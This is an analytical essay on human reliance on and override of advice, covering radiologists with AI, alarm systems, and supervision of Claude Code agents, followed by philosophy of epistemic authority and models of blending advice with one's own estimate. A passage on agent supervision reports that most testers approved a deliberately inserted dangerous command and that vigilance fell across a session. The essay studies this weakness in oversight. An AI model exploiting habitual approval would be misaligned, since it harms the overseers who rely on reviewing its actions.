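The idea of a single range is harder to defend when the two readings overlap. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a clear abnormality and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI gives 25%. Because 25% is above the usual 10%, the AI's figure looks like further evidence of disease. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight will raise the estimate to about 82%. But a radiologist who remembers that the AI saw the same abnormality would have expected a higher figure from it, and might sensibly lower the estimate.

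The radiologist who went up to 82% relied fully on the AI according to the evidence equation, which puts the response at the top of its range. The same response has a weight of advice of about −0.6, below the bottom of that measure's range, because the radiologist started at 60%, saw the AI's estimate of 25% and moved the other way. The measures disagree because the weight of advice treats advice as a number to approach, while the evidence equation treats it as evidence to add to what one already knows. Anyone who says that reliance is a matter of degree should therefore specify what they are measuring.

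Such cases seem fairly common. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of the assessments, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move in the opposite direction from someone who allowed for it. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction left the radiologists further from the specialists' opinion, and giving it more weight would have made that worse. The radiologists needed to interpret the prediction differently, and no position on a scale from ignoring it to adopting it can represent that.

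Being able to put responses on a scale doesn't show that one process produced them. We could rank a company's employees by how late they arrive, but one may have overslept while another was stuck behind an accident. Similarly, a planner who changes a forecast by 2% may be hedging or may just want to show that they contributed, and a manager who wants fewer pointless changes would need to treat the two cases differently.

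Defenders can fairly say that they only want to describe people's responses, and for doses and forecasts the range does this far better than a count of acceptances and overrides. The view is harder to defend as an explanation of those responses, because other processes could produce the same pattern and would have to be ruled out. Agarwal and colleagues tested one alternative, in which a radiologist simply reports whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed case. Under that rule the AI could never lower anyone's estimate, but on average the radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. The weighted model also fitted the data better. These results support graded updating, though the alternative was crude.

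The explanatory version of the view also makes a prediction that could prove false. If a single weight governs how a person responds to all advice, raising it will make them follow more of both good and bad advice, and lowering it will make them follow less of both. If someone starts following more good advice and rejecting more bad advice, something besides that weight must have changed, such as how well they understand the case.

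## The view that they vary separately

People can act on a system's warnings without being reassured by its silence. A nurse may go to the bedside whenever a monitor sounds but still check on patients whose monitors are quiet, because monitors have missed problems before. Describing this nurse's reliance on the monitors with one number would be misleading.

Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, separated the two behaviours in 2004. Alarm compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and alarm reliance means refraining from action while it is silent. (Meyer's own word for alarm reliance is simply "reliance", in a much narrower sense than usual.)

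Each behaviour has its own override. The nurse can override an alarm by ignoring it, and silence by acting anyway. Silence counts as advice only if the nurse knows that the monitor is on and would sound if it detected a problem.

### Why the two should depend on different errors

Suppose a monitoring system watches 100 patients, and 20 of them get worse.

| | Patient gets worse | Patient stays stable | Total |
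|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Alarm stays silent | 4 | 56 | 60 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16/40, or 40%. The negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct, here 56/60, or about 93%. False alarms lower the positive value, and missed problems lower the negative one.

A nurse who knows only whether the alarm has sounded can use a threshold to decide whether to go, much as a doctor does when deciding whether to treat. If missing a problem is nine times as bad as a wasted visit, the nurse should go whenever the chance of a problem is above 10%. When the alarm sounds, that chance is the positive predictive value of 40%, so the nurse should go. When the alarm is silent, the chance is 100% minus the negative predictive value, or about 7%, so the nurse should stay.

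The nurse never needs both predictive values at once. Once the alarm has sounded, it doesn't matter how often its silence is wrong. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, conclude from this that compliance should depend only on the alarm's positive predictive value, and reliance only on its negative predictive value.

More false alarms can be a good reason to rely less on an alarm system's silence. Suppose the system becomes more sensitive to harmless changes and gives 48 false alarms instead of 24, while still missing four problems. It is now silent only 36 times, and four of those silences are wrong, so the chance of a problem during silence rises to 11%. The nurse should start checking patients when the alarm is silent, even though the system misses no more problems than before. To find out whether people confuse the two kinds of error,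 an experimenter has to change one predictive value and hold the other constant.

### What happened when researchers changed the errors

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, describes an experiment in which 32 students did two tasks at once. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and pressed a button if the gauge left its safe range. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic, and the safe range changed every 30 seconds. One group had no alarm. The other three groups had alarms that performed differently over 80 trials, and the researchers told these students what kind of errors to expect.

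| Alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Failures missed | Correct silences | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

The researchers measured alarm compliance by how fast students responded to a true alarm. Students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds and those with the miss-prone alarm took 0.37, so misses did not appear to reduce compliance. Students with many false alarms took 1.69 seconds. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, but apparently looked at the gauge first. If the researchers had recorded only whether students pressed the button, this group would have seemed almost as compliant as the others.

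The researchers measured alarm reliance by how well students tracked the target before anything had happened in a trial. Someone who trusts the alarm's silence can ignore the gauge and concentrate on the joystick. Tracking suffered with the miss-prone alarm, as Meyer's distinction would predict, but it also suffered with the alarm that gave false alarms. That alarm never missed a failure, so students could safely trust its silence, yet they tracked the target worse than students who had no alarm.

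The false alarms therefore lowered both alarm compliance and alarm reliance, while the misses lowered only alarm reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may have convinced students that the whole system was bad. They add that the frequent sounds may simply have been disruptive.

Students sometimes overrode the miss-prone alarm when it was right. They pressed the button for 95% of the failures it missed, but also in 18% of the trials where its silence was correct, compared with 7% for students with the perfect alarm. They probably rejected more bad advice partly because they became more willing to reject advice in general.

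As Dixon and colleagues acknowledge, a result like this can't establish that two processes are involved, because a single level of trust could produce the same pattern. For example, everyone's trust might start at 10 and fall to 8 after misses but to 4 after false alarms. If people stopped relying on silence when trust fell below 9, but stopped complying with alarms only when it fell below 6, misses would affect only reliance and false alarms would affect both behaviours, as in the experiment.

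Stephen Rice's *Examining Single- and Multiple-Process Theories of Trust in Automation* (2009) reports a result that is harder to explain with a single level of trust. Participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that tended towards either false alarms or misses. False alarms greatly reduced alarm compliance and slightly reduced alarm reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. If there were only one level of trust, whichever error lowered it more should have reduced both behaviours more.

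Complete independence doesn't fit Rice's result either, because each kind of error also affected the behaviour that should have depended only on the other kind. The simplest explanation is that people form a general opinion of the aid as well as separate opinions of its alarms and its silences. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models in a similar target-detection task and concluded that only a multiple-process model explained what people did.

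Wiczorek and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because their system made both kinds of error and they changed one predictive value at a time. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images that appeared for two seconds. In some blocks a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") came before the image, and other blocks had no cue. The researchers compared how readily students reported a threat after each cue and without one. After every trial they told students whether their answer was right, so a miss was as easy to notice as a false alarm.

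For two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time, and the green cue was right either 75% or 95% of the time. The green cue's accuracy did not significantly affect how students responded to the red one. For the other two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, and the red cue was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Students relied on the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but showed no sign of doing so when the red cue was right only 75% of the time.

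Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm. If so, anything that makes the system look worse could stop them trusting it when it signals that all is well. The groups had only about 15 students each, so a small effect of the green cue on alarm compliance could have gone unnoticed. Rice did find an effect in that direction.

The two behaviours are therefore not strictly independent. False alarms reduce alarm reliance in all three experiments, while misses have little or no effect on alarm compliance. But the behaviours differ enough that a single number would leave out a lot. Suppose a child welfare screener and a risk system disagree 20 times. The screener follows the system in nine of the ten cases where it recommends a visit, but in only one of the ten where it recommends closing the case. The reliance level is 0.5, the same as for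 someone who decides by tossing a coin.

Accepting and overriding any one alarm are still opposites, but how people respond to "act" varies separately from how they respond to "don't act".

### AI agents that act unless someone stops them

A more recent argument for separate behaviours is based on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only recommending what to do. A programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve each action before it happens, or approve everything in advance and interrupt if something goes wrong.

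Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users both automatically approve the agent's actions and interrupt it more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the periods from when it starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

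Approval and override would be unlikely to increase together if they were opposites. Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The company also warns that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that new users start with settings that require approval.

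The interruption figures don't include refusals by users who approve actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse about 3% of permission requests. If every turn contained five requests, each with a 3% chance of refusal, about 14% of turns would include at least one refusal. Losing those refusals under automatic approval could easily outweigh a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%, so experienced users may be overriding the agent less often overall.

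Counting by turns is also a problem, because a turn can contain one action or a hundred, and a longer turn has more that might need interrupting. Interruptions per turn rose by a factor of 1.8, so if experienced users' turns contained more than 1.8 times as many actions, interruptions per action fell.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much turns might vary. In about 400,000 sessions, each prompt led to roughly five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. After the researchers adjusted for the type of work, the users' occupations and other factors, the number of actions rose by only 9% for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, or about 41% from the lowest level to the highest.

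| Assumption about experienced users' turns | Actions per turn, new users | Actions per turn, experienced users | Interruptions per 100 actions, new users | Interruptions per 100 actions, experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 41% longer | 5 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| As long as experts' turns | 5 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

These are only illustrations, because expertise at a task is different from experience with the product. A programmer with 750 sessions may be a novice in a new programming language. But with plausible numbers, the rate per action could have risen or fallen, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

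The share of sessions with full automatic approval at least doubled, while interruptions rose by slightly less. So even if turns stayed the same length, interruptions may not have kept up with the number of unreviewed actions.

Many interruptions aren't disagreements. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent without overriding it because they had already got enough help (7%). Others wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed their requirements (5%).

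### Newer evidence on supervision

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. They nevertheless handed over much more of the work. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code that users kept rose from under 20% to over 50%.

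This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because the study tracked changes over calendar time rather than as each user gained experience. It does suggest that more delegation doesn't have to come with more interruptions.

Interruptions were also a small part of how these programmers rejected the agent's work. On about 46% of prompts in Claude Code, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model to classify the responses. The rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all of the final code or none of it. The user of a program written entirely by AI may therefore have rejected several earlier versions, even if the finished program looks like complete acceptance.

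The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users often went on to object, so they would have been unwise to take the lack of a question as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Averages don't show whether the people who approve actions in advance are the same people who interrupt. Wu, Wermke and colleagues come closer in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) by asking 203 developers about several of their habits. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, and the difference was not significant. How carefully someone checks code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they check commands, which can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

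That is fairly good evidence that different kinds of supervision vary separately. But it doesn't support the idea that people make up for less of one kind with more of another. Developers who gave agents more autonomy generally approved actions with less scrutiny, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. Of all the developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so some may have compensated that way. Wu and colleagues relied on developers' own reports, and people may overestimate how closely they watch.

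### Whether approving in advance is a response to advice

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the programmer sees a recommendation and can accept or reject it. Someone who turns on automatic approval hasn't seen any of the commands yet. They have delegated the decision to the agent, and it seems a stretch to say they have accepted advice they never received. Interrupting the agent is closer to an override, provided the person saw what it was doing and wanted something else.

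It isn't very surprising that automatic approval and interruptions can rise together. A manager who gives an employee more freedom may also correct the employee more often, since there is more unsupervised work to correct. The manager first decides who should do the work and later decides whether the work was good, with different information each time.

Delegation can still be selective. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the technology company Gusto who normally uses auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. When the work involves live infrastructure, the engineer turns auto mode off and verifies each action by hand. This resembles conditional reliance, except that the engineer sets the condition before the agent has proposed anything. The example comes from Anthropic's own marketing, so it isn't evidence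 of how common such caution is.

The rate of automatic approval will also be harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so a user who never opens the settings may now look like someone who has decided to trust the agent.

Requests for permission are better evidence of how people treat advice, because the user has something specific to accept or reject. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People who seem to accept everything may therefore be quite critical when asked about something else. Most individual commands are probably harmless, though, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless.

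Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The more requests testers had already dealt with, the less likely they were to stop the one that mattered, which is evidence against the view that following good advice and rejecting bad advice are unrelated. Approving may have become a habit, though tiredness could also explain the decline. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers, and Anthropic used the results to justify letting an automated check replace human approval. But the drop is large, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can keep accepting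 routine recommendations without getting worse at noticing a bad one.

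## Whether following advice means weighing it or setting one's own judgment aside

Suppose two hospital pharmacists each check 500 doses recommended by a software system and accept them all. One compares each dose with the patient's notes and sometimes has doubts, but always concludes that the recommendation outweighs them. The other has decided that the system's recommendations are more reliable than their own judgment, and no longer takes such doubts into account. Their records are identical, but they may be relying on the system in different ways.

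Philosophers disagree about how much weighing advice differs from setting one's own judgment aside, and about which is rational. They mostly discuss human experts, and they ask how people should treat a better judge rather than how people actually do. Still, the dispute bears on whether relying on AI advice and overriding it form a single range. Deferring belongs at one end of that range if it just means giving advice a lot of weight, but it is a different kind of response if it means leaving one's own reasons out of the decision.

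### Advice that replaces one's own reasons

The debate grew out of the philosophy of law. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. On his account, a legitimate authority's directive preempts the other reasons a person is weighing, which means it takes their place instead of being weighed alongside them.

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends this idea from action to belief. On her account, when a person recognises someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces the person's own reasons instead of adding to them. If the authority had reached the opposite conclusion, the person would have had reason to believe that instead. Raz excludes only reasons against what the authority requires, while Zagzebski also excludes reasons in favour of it.

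The person still knows their own reasons but doesn't weigh them when deciding. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the view, explains this in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver knows that they are in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but neither affects the decision. A person is justified in believing an authority in this way when they conscientiously judge that they will do better by believing the authority than by working the question out themselves. They use their judgment to decide whom to follow, and then don't use it again on each question.

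Setting one's own judgment aside is different from giving it very little weight, though someone could object that it is just the far end of the range, where advice gets all the weight. If the pharmacist's doubts about a dose count even slightly, strong enough doubts could outweigh the system's advice, which could not happen if they counted for nothing.

### What departing from a better judge costs

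In *The Morality of Freedom* (1988), Raz argues for preemption on grounds of accuracy, in what Lackey calls the Track Record Argument. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do on some kind of question. They make up their own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight when it differs from theirs. They will be wrong only as often as the authority in cases where this changes their mind, but as often as before in the rest. To match the authority's record, they have to follow the authority every time.

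For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which an advisor is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 630 questions and both wrong on 30. They will disagree on the other 340, where the advisor will be right 270 times and the person 70 times.

Suppose the person overrides the advice in half of these disagreements, the ones where their own reasons feel strong, but that feeling is unrelated to who is right. They will correct 35 of the advisor's mistakes and introduce 135 of their own, so their score will fall from 900 to 800.

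| How the person handles the 340 disagreements | Departures from the advice | Departures that are right | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advisor | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Departs when their own grounds feel strong, but the feeling is uninformative | 170 | 35 | 800 |
| Departs only when certain, and is right in three quarters of those cases | 40 | 30 | 920 |
| Always keeps their own answer | 340 | 70 | 700 |

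Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments that, as Lackey reports, compare people with rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, so if they can't tell when red is coming, they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

However, Raz assumes that there is "no other relevant information available", and people often have some. The person who scores 920 knows that their certainty is a fairly good sign that the advisor is wrong. Lackey recommends policies of this kind, such as following an authority except when one is certain that the authority is mistaken, and thinks they would beat following the authority every time. This is too optimistic as a general claim, because with two possible answers, departing from advice helps only if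 the person is right in more than half of the cases where they depart. In this example, they would have to be right more than 90% of the time when they feel certain, which is a demanding standard.

A more damaging objection from Lackey is that even if people should follow an authority every time, that doesn't mean they should stop weighing reasons, because the authority's word might outweigh their other reasons every time. In the example, the advisor's answer is evidence with odds of 9 to 1, and the person's own answer is evidence with odds of 7 to 3. When they disagree, the combined odds favour the advisor by 27 to 7, which gives the advisor about a 79% probability of being right. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly, and has nothing else to go on, will therefore follow the advisor in all 340 disagreements and score 900, the same as someone who ignores their own view.

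Someone who weighs the advice against their own judgment will also know when to be less sure of it. The advisor is right in about 95% of the cases where the two agree and 79% of those where they don't, so anyone with time for a few second opinions should seek them in the cases of disagreement. Someone who ignores their own view knows only that the advisor is right 90% of the time overall.

The accuracy argument is therefore a good reason to distrust one's weaker grounds, but not to exclude them if one can weigh them properly. In practice, many people can't. For example, most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment would probably have done better to adopt the AI's probabilities unchanged.

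### When the advice is absurd

Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisors, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else we know. A jury often hears experts from both sides and has to judge between them. If an expert's word replaced the jurors' own reasoning, the jurors would have little left to decide.

Plainly wrong advice is a particular problem for preemption. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. If the doctor's word replaces all of the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds for objecting. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because they trust the doctor less than they trust their own belief that 4,000 pills is too many. But as long as they conscientiously think the doctor is the better guide, the instruction still preempts their own view.

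Lackey argues that this answer brings weighing back in. The rule is now to follow an authority unless there is strong evidence that they aren't one, and people who weigh evidence would accept that too. It is also unclear how the instruction could seem absurd to the patient if they have set aside everything they know about pills. And some people never withdraw their trust. In Lackey's example, a churchgoer trusts a pastor on moral questions, and the pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men. If the whole community believes this, the churchgoer may see no reason to doubt the pastor's authority.

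Preemption can also give odd results when the advice is right. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), by Christoph Jäger, argues that the problems are especially serious when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a radiologist sees a fracture on a scan and an AI then reports the same fracture. On Zagzebski's version, the radiologist should now believe in the fracture only because the AI reported it, and no longer because the crack is visible. If the AI later turned out to be faulty, the radiologist would have no reason left for the belief, even though the crack would still be visible on the scan.

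Lackey has a related worry about people who rely on an authority for years. They don't need to collect their own evidence, so they have little to fall back on if they stop trusting the authority. They may also be unable to explain what they believe. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist hasn't seen the details and can't answer questions about it. A professional who follows an unexplained AI recommendation could be in the same position.

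### Evidence the expert has already considered

In *Epistemic Authority*, a paper with the same main title as Zagzebski's book, Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version of preemption. They base it on undercutting defeat, which occurs when new information shows that a person's evidence doesn't support their belief.

Suppose a factory worker sees some parts that look red and believes they are red. If a colleague says the parts are white, the worker can weigh this against what they see. If the colleague instead says a red lamp is shining on the parts, how they look is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid the red is, and looking again won't help.

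According to Constantin and Grundmann, learning what an authority believes gives a layperson good reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated the layperson's own evidence. The layperson should then stop relying on that evidence directly.

Thomas Grundmann gives the argument in more detail in *Preemptive Authority*. A layperson who adds their own evidence to the expert's verdict will reach a conclusion at least slightly different from the expert's. But the verdict is probably the rational response to all the evidence, including the layperson's, so departing from it is probably a mistake. The layperson may, for instance, be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the X-rays.

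This reply also affects the example of the 1,000 questions, because the figures of 95% and 79% assumed that the two people's mistakes were unrelated. If the advisor has already considered everything the person noticed, the person's disagreement may add no new information. Confidence in the advisor should then be 90% whether or not the two agree.

Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that they have evidence the expert lacks, that the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. These limits matter a great deal for AI advice. A nurse who sees that a patient's drip has come loose, for example, has evidence that isn't available to a system working from the patient's records.

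Even then, the nurse could defer to the system's judgment. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines someone who has secretly seeded the clouds to make rain and knows that the weather forecaster, unaware of this, thinks rain is only 5% likely. If this person trusts the forecaster's judgment completely, they should believe what the forecaster would believe after learning about the seeding. The record would show an override of the 5% forecast, although the person deferred completely to the forecaster's reasoning and only added a missing fact.

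Grundmann handles absurd advice differently from Zagzebski, arguing that an expert's word preempts only reasons from the expert's field and leaves other reasons available. The patient can't reject the 4,000 pills on medical grounds, but can reason that they would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them, so most doctors presumably disagree. Someone whose calculator displays 2 + 2 = 5 can rely on knowing the answer given by mathematicians and in textbooks. Grundmann considers eight absurd verdicts and finds such grounds for rejecting six.

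Grundmann accepts that, on this answer, a patient in an isolated community who has no idea what other doctors prescribe would have no reason to reject the 4,000 pills. Grundmann adds that the patient might need a second opinion when their life is at stake, but this would apply equally to an ordinary prescription. It seems more plausible that the size of the dose is itself a reason for doubt.

Grundmann is right, though, that advice can seem absurd and still be correct. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host then opens another door that doesn't hide the prize and offers a switch to the remaining one. About 85% of people refuse, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Expert findings often conflict with what laypeople believe, so a layperson's sense that something is absurd may be least reliable when an expert is speaking.

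### Disagreement between equals

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. Someone who adopts a forecaster's confidence that it will snow should not do the same if the forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants. Elga therefore concentrates on partial deference, starting with deference to epistemic peers. A person's epistemic peer is someone they consider as likely as themselves to be right if the two disagree.

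On Elga's equal weight view, a person who learns that a peer disagrees should think it 50% likely that they themselves are right. Suppose two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one friend were 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, that friend would eventually conclude that they were the better judge, without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd, because disagreement alone can't show who made the mistakes.

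The view also applies when one judge is more reliable than the other, and its answer is always a degree of confidence. If a person thinks beforehand that an advisor would be right in 80% of their disagreements, they should be 80% confident that the advisor is right when they disagree. For the 340 disagreements in the earlier example, the figure is 79%. Someone who must answer yes or no would still have to choose one side.

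Elga's view still requires people to set aside some of their own judgment. When they estimate who is more likely to be right, they have to leave out the detailed reasoning that led them to their answer. Otherwise they could go through that reasoning again and decide in their own favour. Elga's view therefore gives a graded result but restricts which reasons a person may use, which makes the contrast between weighing and preemption less sharp than it first appears.

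Unlike Grundmann, Elga counts a sense of absurdity as evidence. Suppose two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280. The first friend may well have thought beforehand that an answer from the other that seemed insane would probably be wrong. In that case, they can favour their own answer. But if the other friend finds $28 equally insane, and such disputes have gone either way in the past, the first friend should again give their own answer a 50% chance of being right.

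This approach handles absurd advice better than Grundmann's, because people can check how often their sense of absurdity has been right. In *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, Grundmann rejects the equal weight view and argues for preemption between peers as well. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* takes the middle position that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

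### Someone who always follows but would stop at an obvious error

One of the pharmacists who accepted all 500 doses might say they would have refused a dose 100 times too large. They may be wrong, since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, but suppose the pharmacist is right.

On Lackey's view, such a pharmacist could have been weighing the advice all along, with doubts that had never been strong enough to outweigh it. The 500 acceptances and the refusal would come from the same process, and the acceptances would show only that no earlier recommendation had been bad enough to refuse.

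On Zagzebski's view, the pharmacist may have treated the system as an authority until they saw the dose. The refusal would then mark the end of their deference, and they should also become wary of ordinary recommendations they would have accepted the day before.

For Grundmann, it matters why they would have stopped. If they would have stopped because they knew that no other hospital gives such doses, they could have been deferring completely on pharmacology. But if their own knowledge of the drug would have made them refuse, they had not set that knowledge aside.

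Asking the pharmacist how confident they were in each dose they accepted would help show which description is correct. If they were weighing the advice, they should have been less confident whenever they had doubts of their own, even though they gave the recommended dose every time. A log of acceptances can't settle the question. The refusal can't either, because someone who weighs advice would also trust the system less after seeing such a dose.

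## Whether people blend advice with their own estimate or choose between the two

The record of 500 accepted doses could not show whether either pharmacist had weighed the advice. Numerical estimates are more informative, because someone who weighs an advisor's number against their own should usually settle on a number between the two, while someone who chooses one of them will give exactly that number.

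In *Strategies for revising judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) examined how people's weights of advice varied, not just their average. The weights clustered at 0 (no movement), at 1 (full adoption) and around 0.5. Soll and Larrick concluded that people mainly either choose one of the two estimates or average them.

The average weight people give to advice can hide whether they blend it with their own estimate or choose between the two. Suppose ten people see the same advice. Four keep their first estimate, two adopt the advice and four move halfway. The mean weight is 0.40, but nobody moved 40% of the way. A manager who wanted people to use the advice more would do better to find out why four of them didn't move at all, but one who saw only the mean might encourage everyone to move a bit further.

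One person's answers can also look like blending when they are averaged over time. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who keeps their own answer 70% of the time and adopts the advice the other 30%. Their mean weight on the advice is 0.3, although they never average the two answers.

Accounts differ on how often people choose one estimate instead of blending the two. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) write in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that people in four experiments reported by Soll and Larrick chose one estimate in close to 50% of cases, averaged the two in about 20%, and used some other weight in more than 30%. Love and colleagues put the peaks at weights of 0 and 1, where people use one estimate and ignore the other, at only about 10% of responses each. The higher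 figure is more plausible, because Soll and Larrick justified their focus on choosing and averaging by noting that the two strategies covered about two thirds of cases.

### When choosing beats averaging

Soll and Larrick also asked which strategy gives more accurate answers. In their PAR model, this depends on probability, accuracy and redundancy: how likely a person is to identify the better judge, how much the judges differ in accuracy, and how much of their information they share.

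Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If two cities are 300 kilometres apart and two people guess 260 and 320, the average of 290 is closer than either guess. But people who share misleading information tend to err in the same direction, so averaging helps them less.

For a simple version of the comparison, let the better judge's average squared error be 1 and the weaker judge's be k. If neither judge is biased,

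error from averaging = (1 + k + 2r√k) / 4

error from choosing = p + (1 − p) × k

where r is the correlation between their errors and p is the probability of picking the better judge.

Suppose the weaker judge's errors are typically three times as large as the better judge's, so k is 9, and the two judges' errors are unrelated. Averaging their estimates gives a mean squared error of 2.5. Choosing one gives 1 if the person picks the better judge and 9 if they pick the other, so they have to pick correctly more than 81% of the time to beat averaging.

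| Weaker judge's typical error | Correct picks needed if errors are unrelated | Correct picks needed if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the better judge's | Choosing never wins | Choosing never wins |
| Twice as large | 92% | 75% |
| Three times as large | 81% | 72% |
| Four times as large | 78% | 72% |

Soll and Larrick concluded that people should average their own estimate with the advice in most situations. Choosing one estimate is better when one judge is much more accurate and it is easy to tell which one, especially if both judges share a bias. Averaging is therefore less useful to a radiologist when the AI has read the same X-ray.

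Bednarik and Schultze added the option missing from PAR, an average weighted by each judge's accuracy, and calculated what happens when people misjudge their own relative accuracy. Suppose the advisor's error variance is half the judge's, but the judge overrates their own relative accuracy by a factor of three and so believes they are the more accurate of the two. If they choose, they keep their own estimate and gain nothing. Averaging with the weights they believe are right cuts their error variance to 44% of its original level, and simple averaging cuts it to 38%. Choosing is the riskiest strategy for someone who misjudges the advisor, because it can discard the better estimate.

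People who ignore advice may still see the value of averaging. Soll and Mannes, in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged other people's estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about accuracy in both situations. Having made one of the estimates themselves seems to make people more inclined to choose between estimates instead of averaging them.

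### A model with two stages

The psychologist Mark Himmelstein introduced the dual hurdle model in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (2022) to analyse choosing and blending separately.

In the first stage, a person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. The model has one probability for declining and another for adopting, and the remainder is the probability of compromising. Declining gives the advice a weight of 0 and adopting gives it a weight of 1, and in either case the person doesn't go on to the second stage.

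In the second stage, those who compromise settle on a weight between 0 and 1. The model draws this weight from a Beta distribution, which describes quantities in that range. Its shape depends on its mean, which is how far compromisers move on average, and its precision, which is how closely their weights cluster around that mean. If the mean is 0.5 and the precision is 2, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the mean stays at 0.5 and the precision is 20, about two thirds of the weights lie between 0.39 and 0.61.

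The overall average then comes from both stages:

mean weight = probability of adopting + probability of compromising × compromisers' mean weight

For the ten people above, this is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.40.

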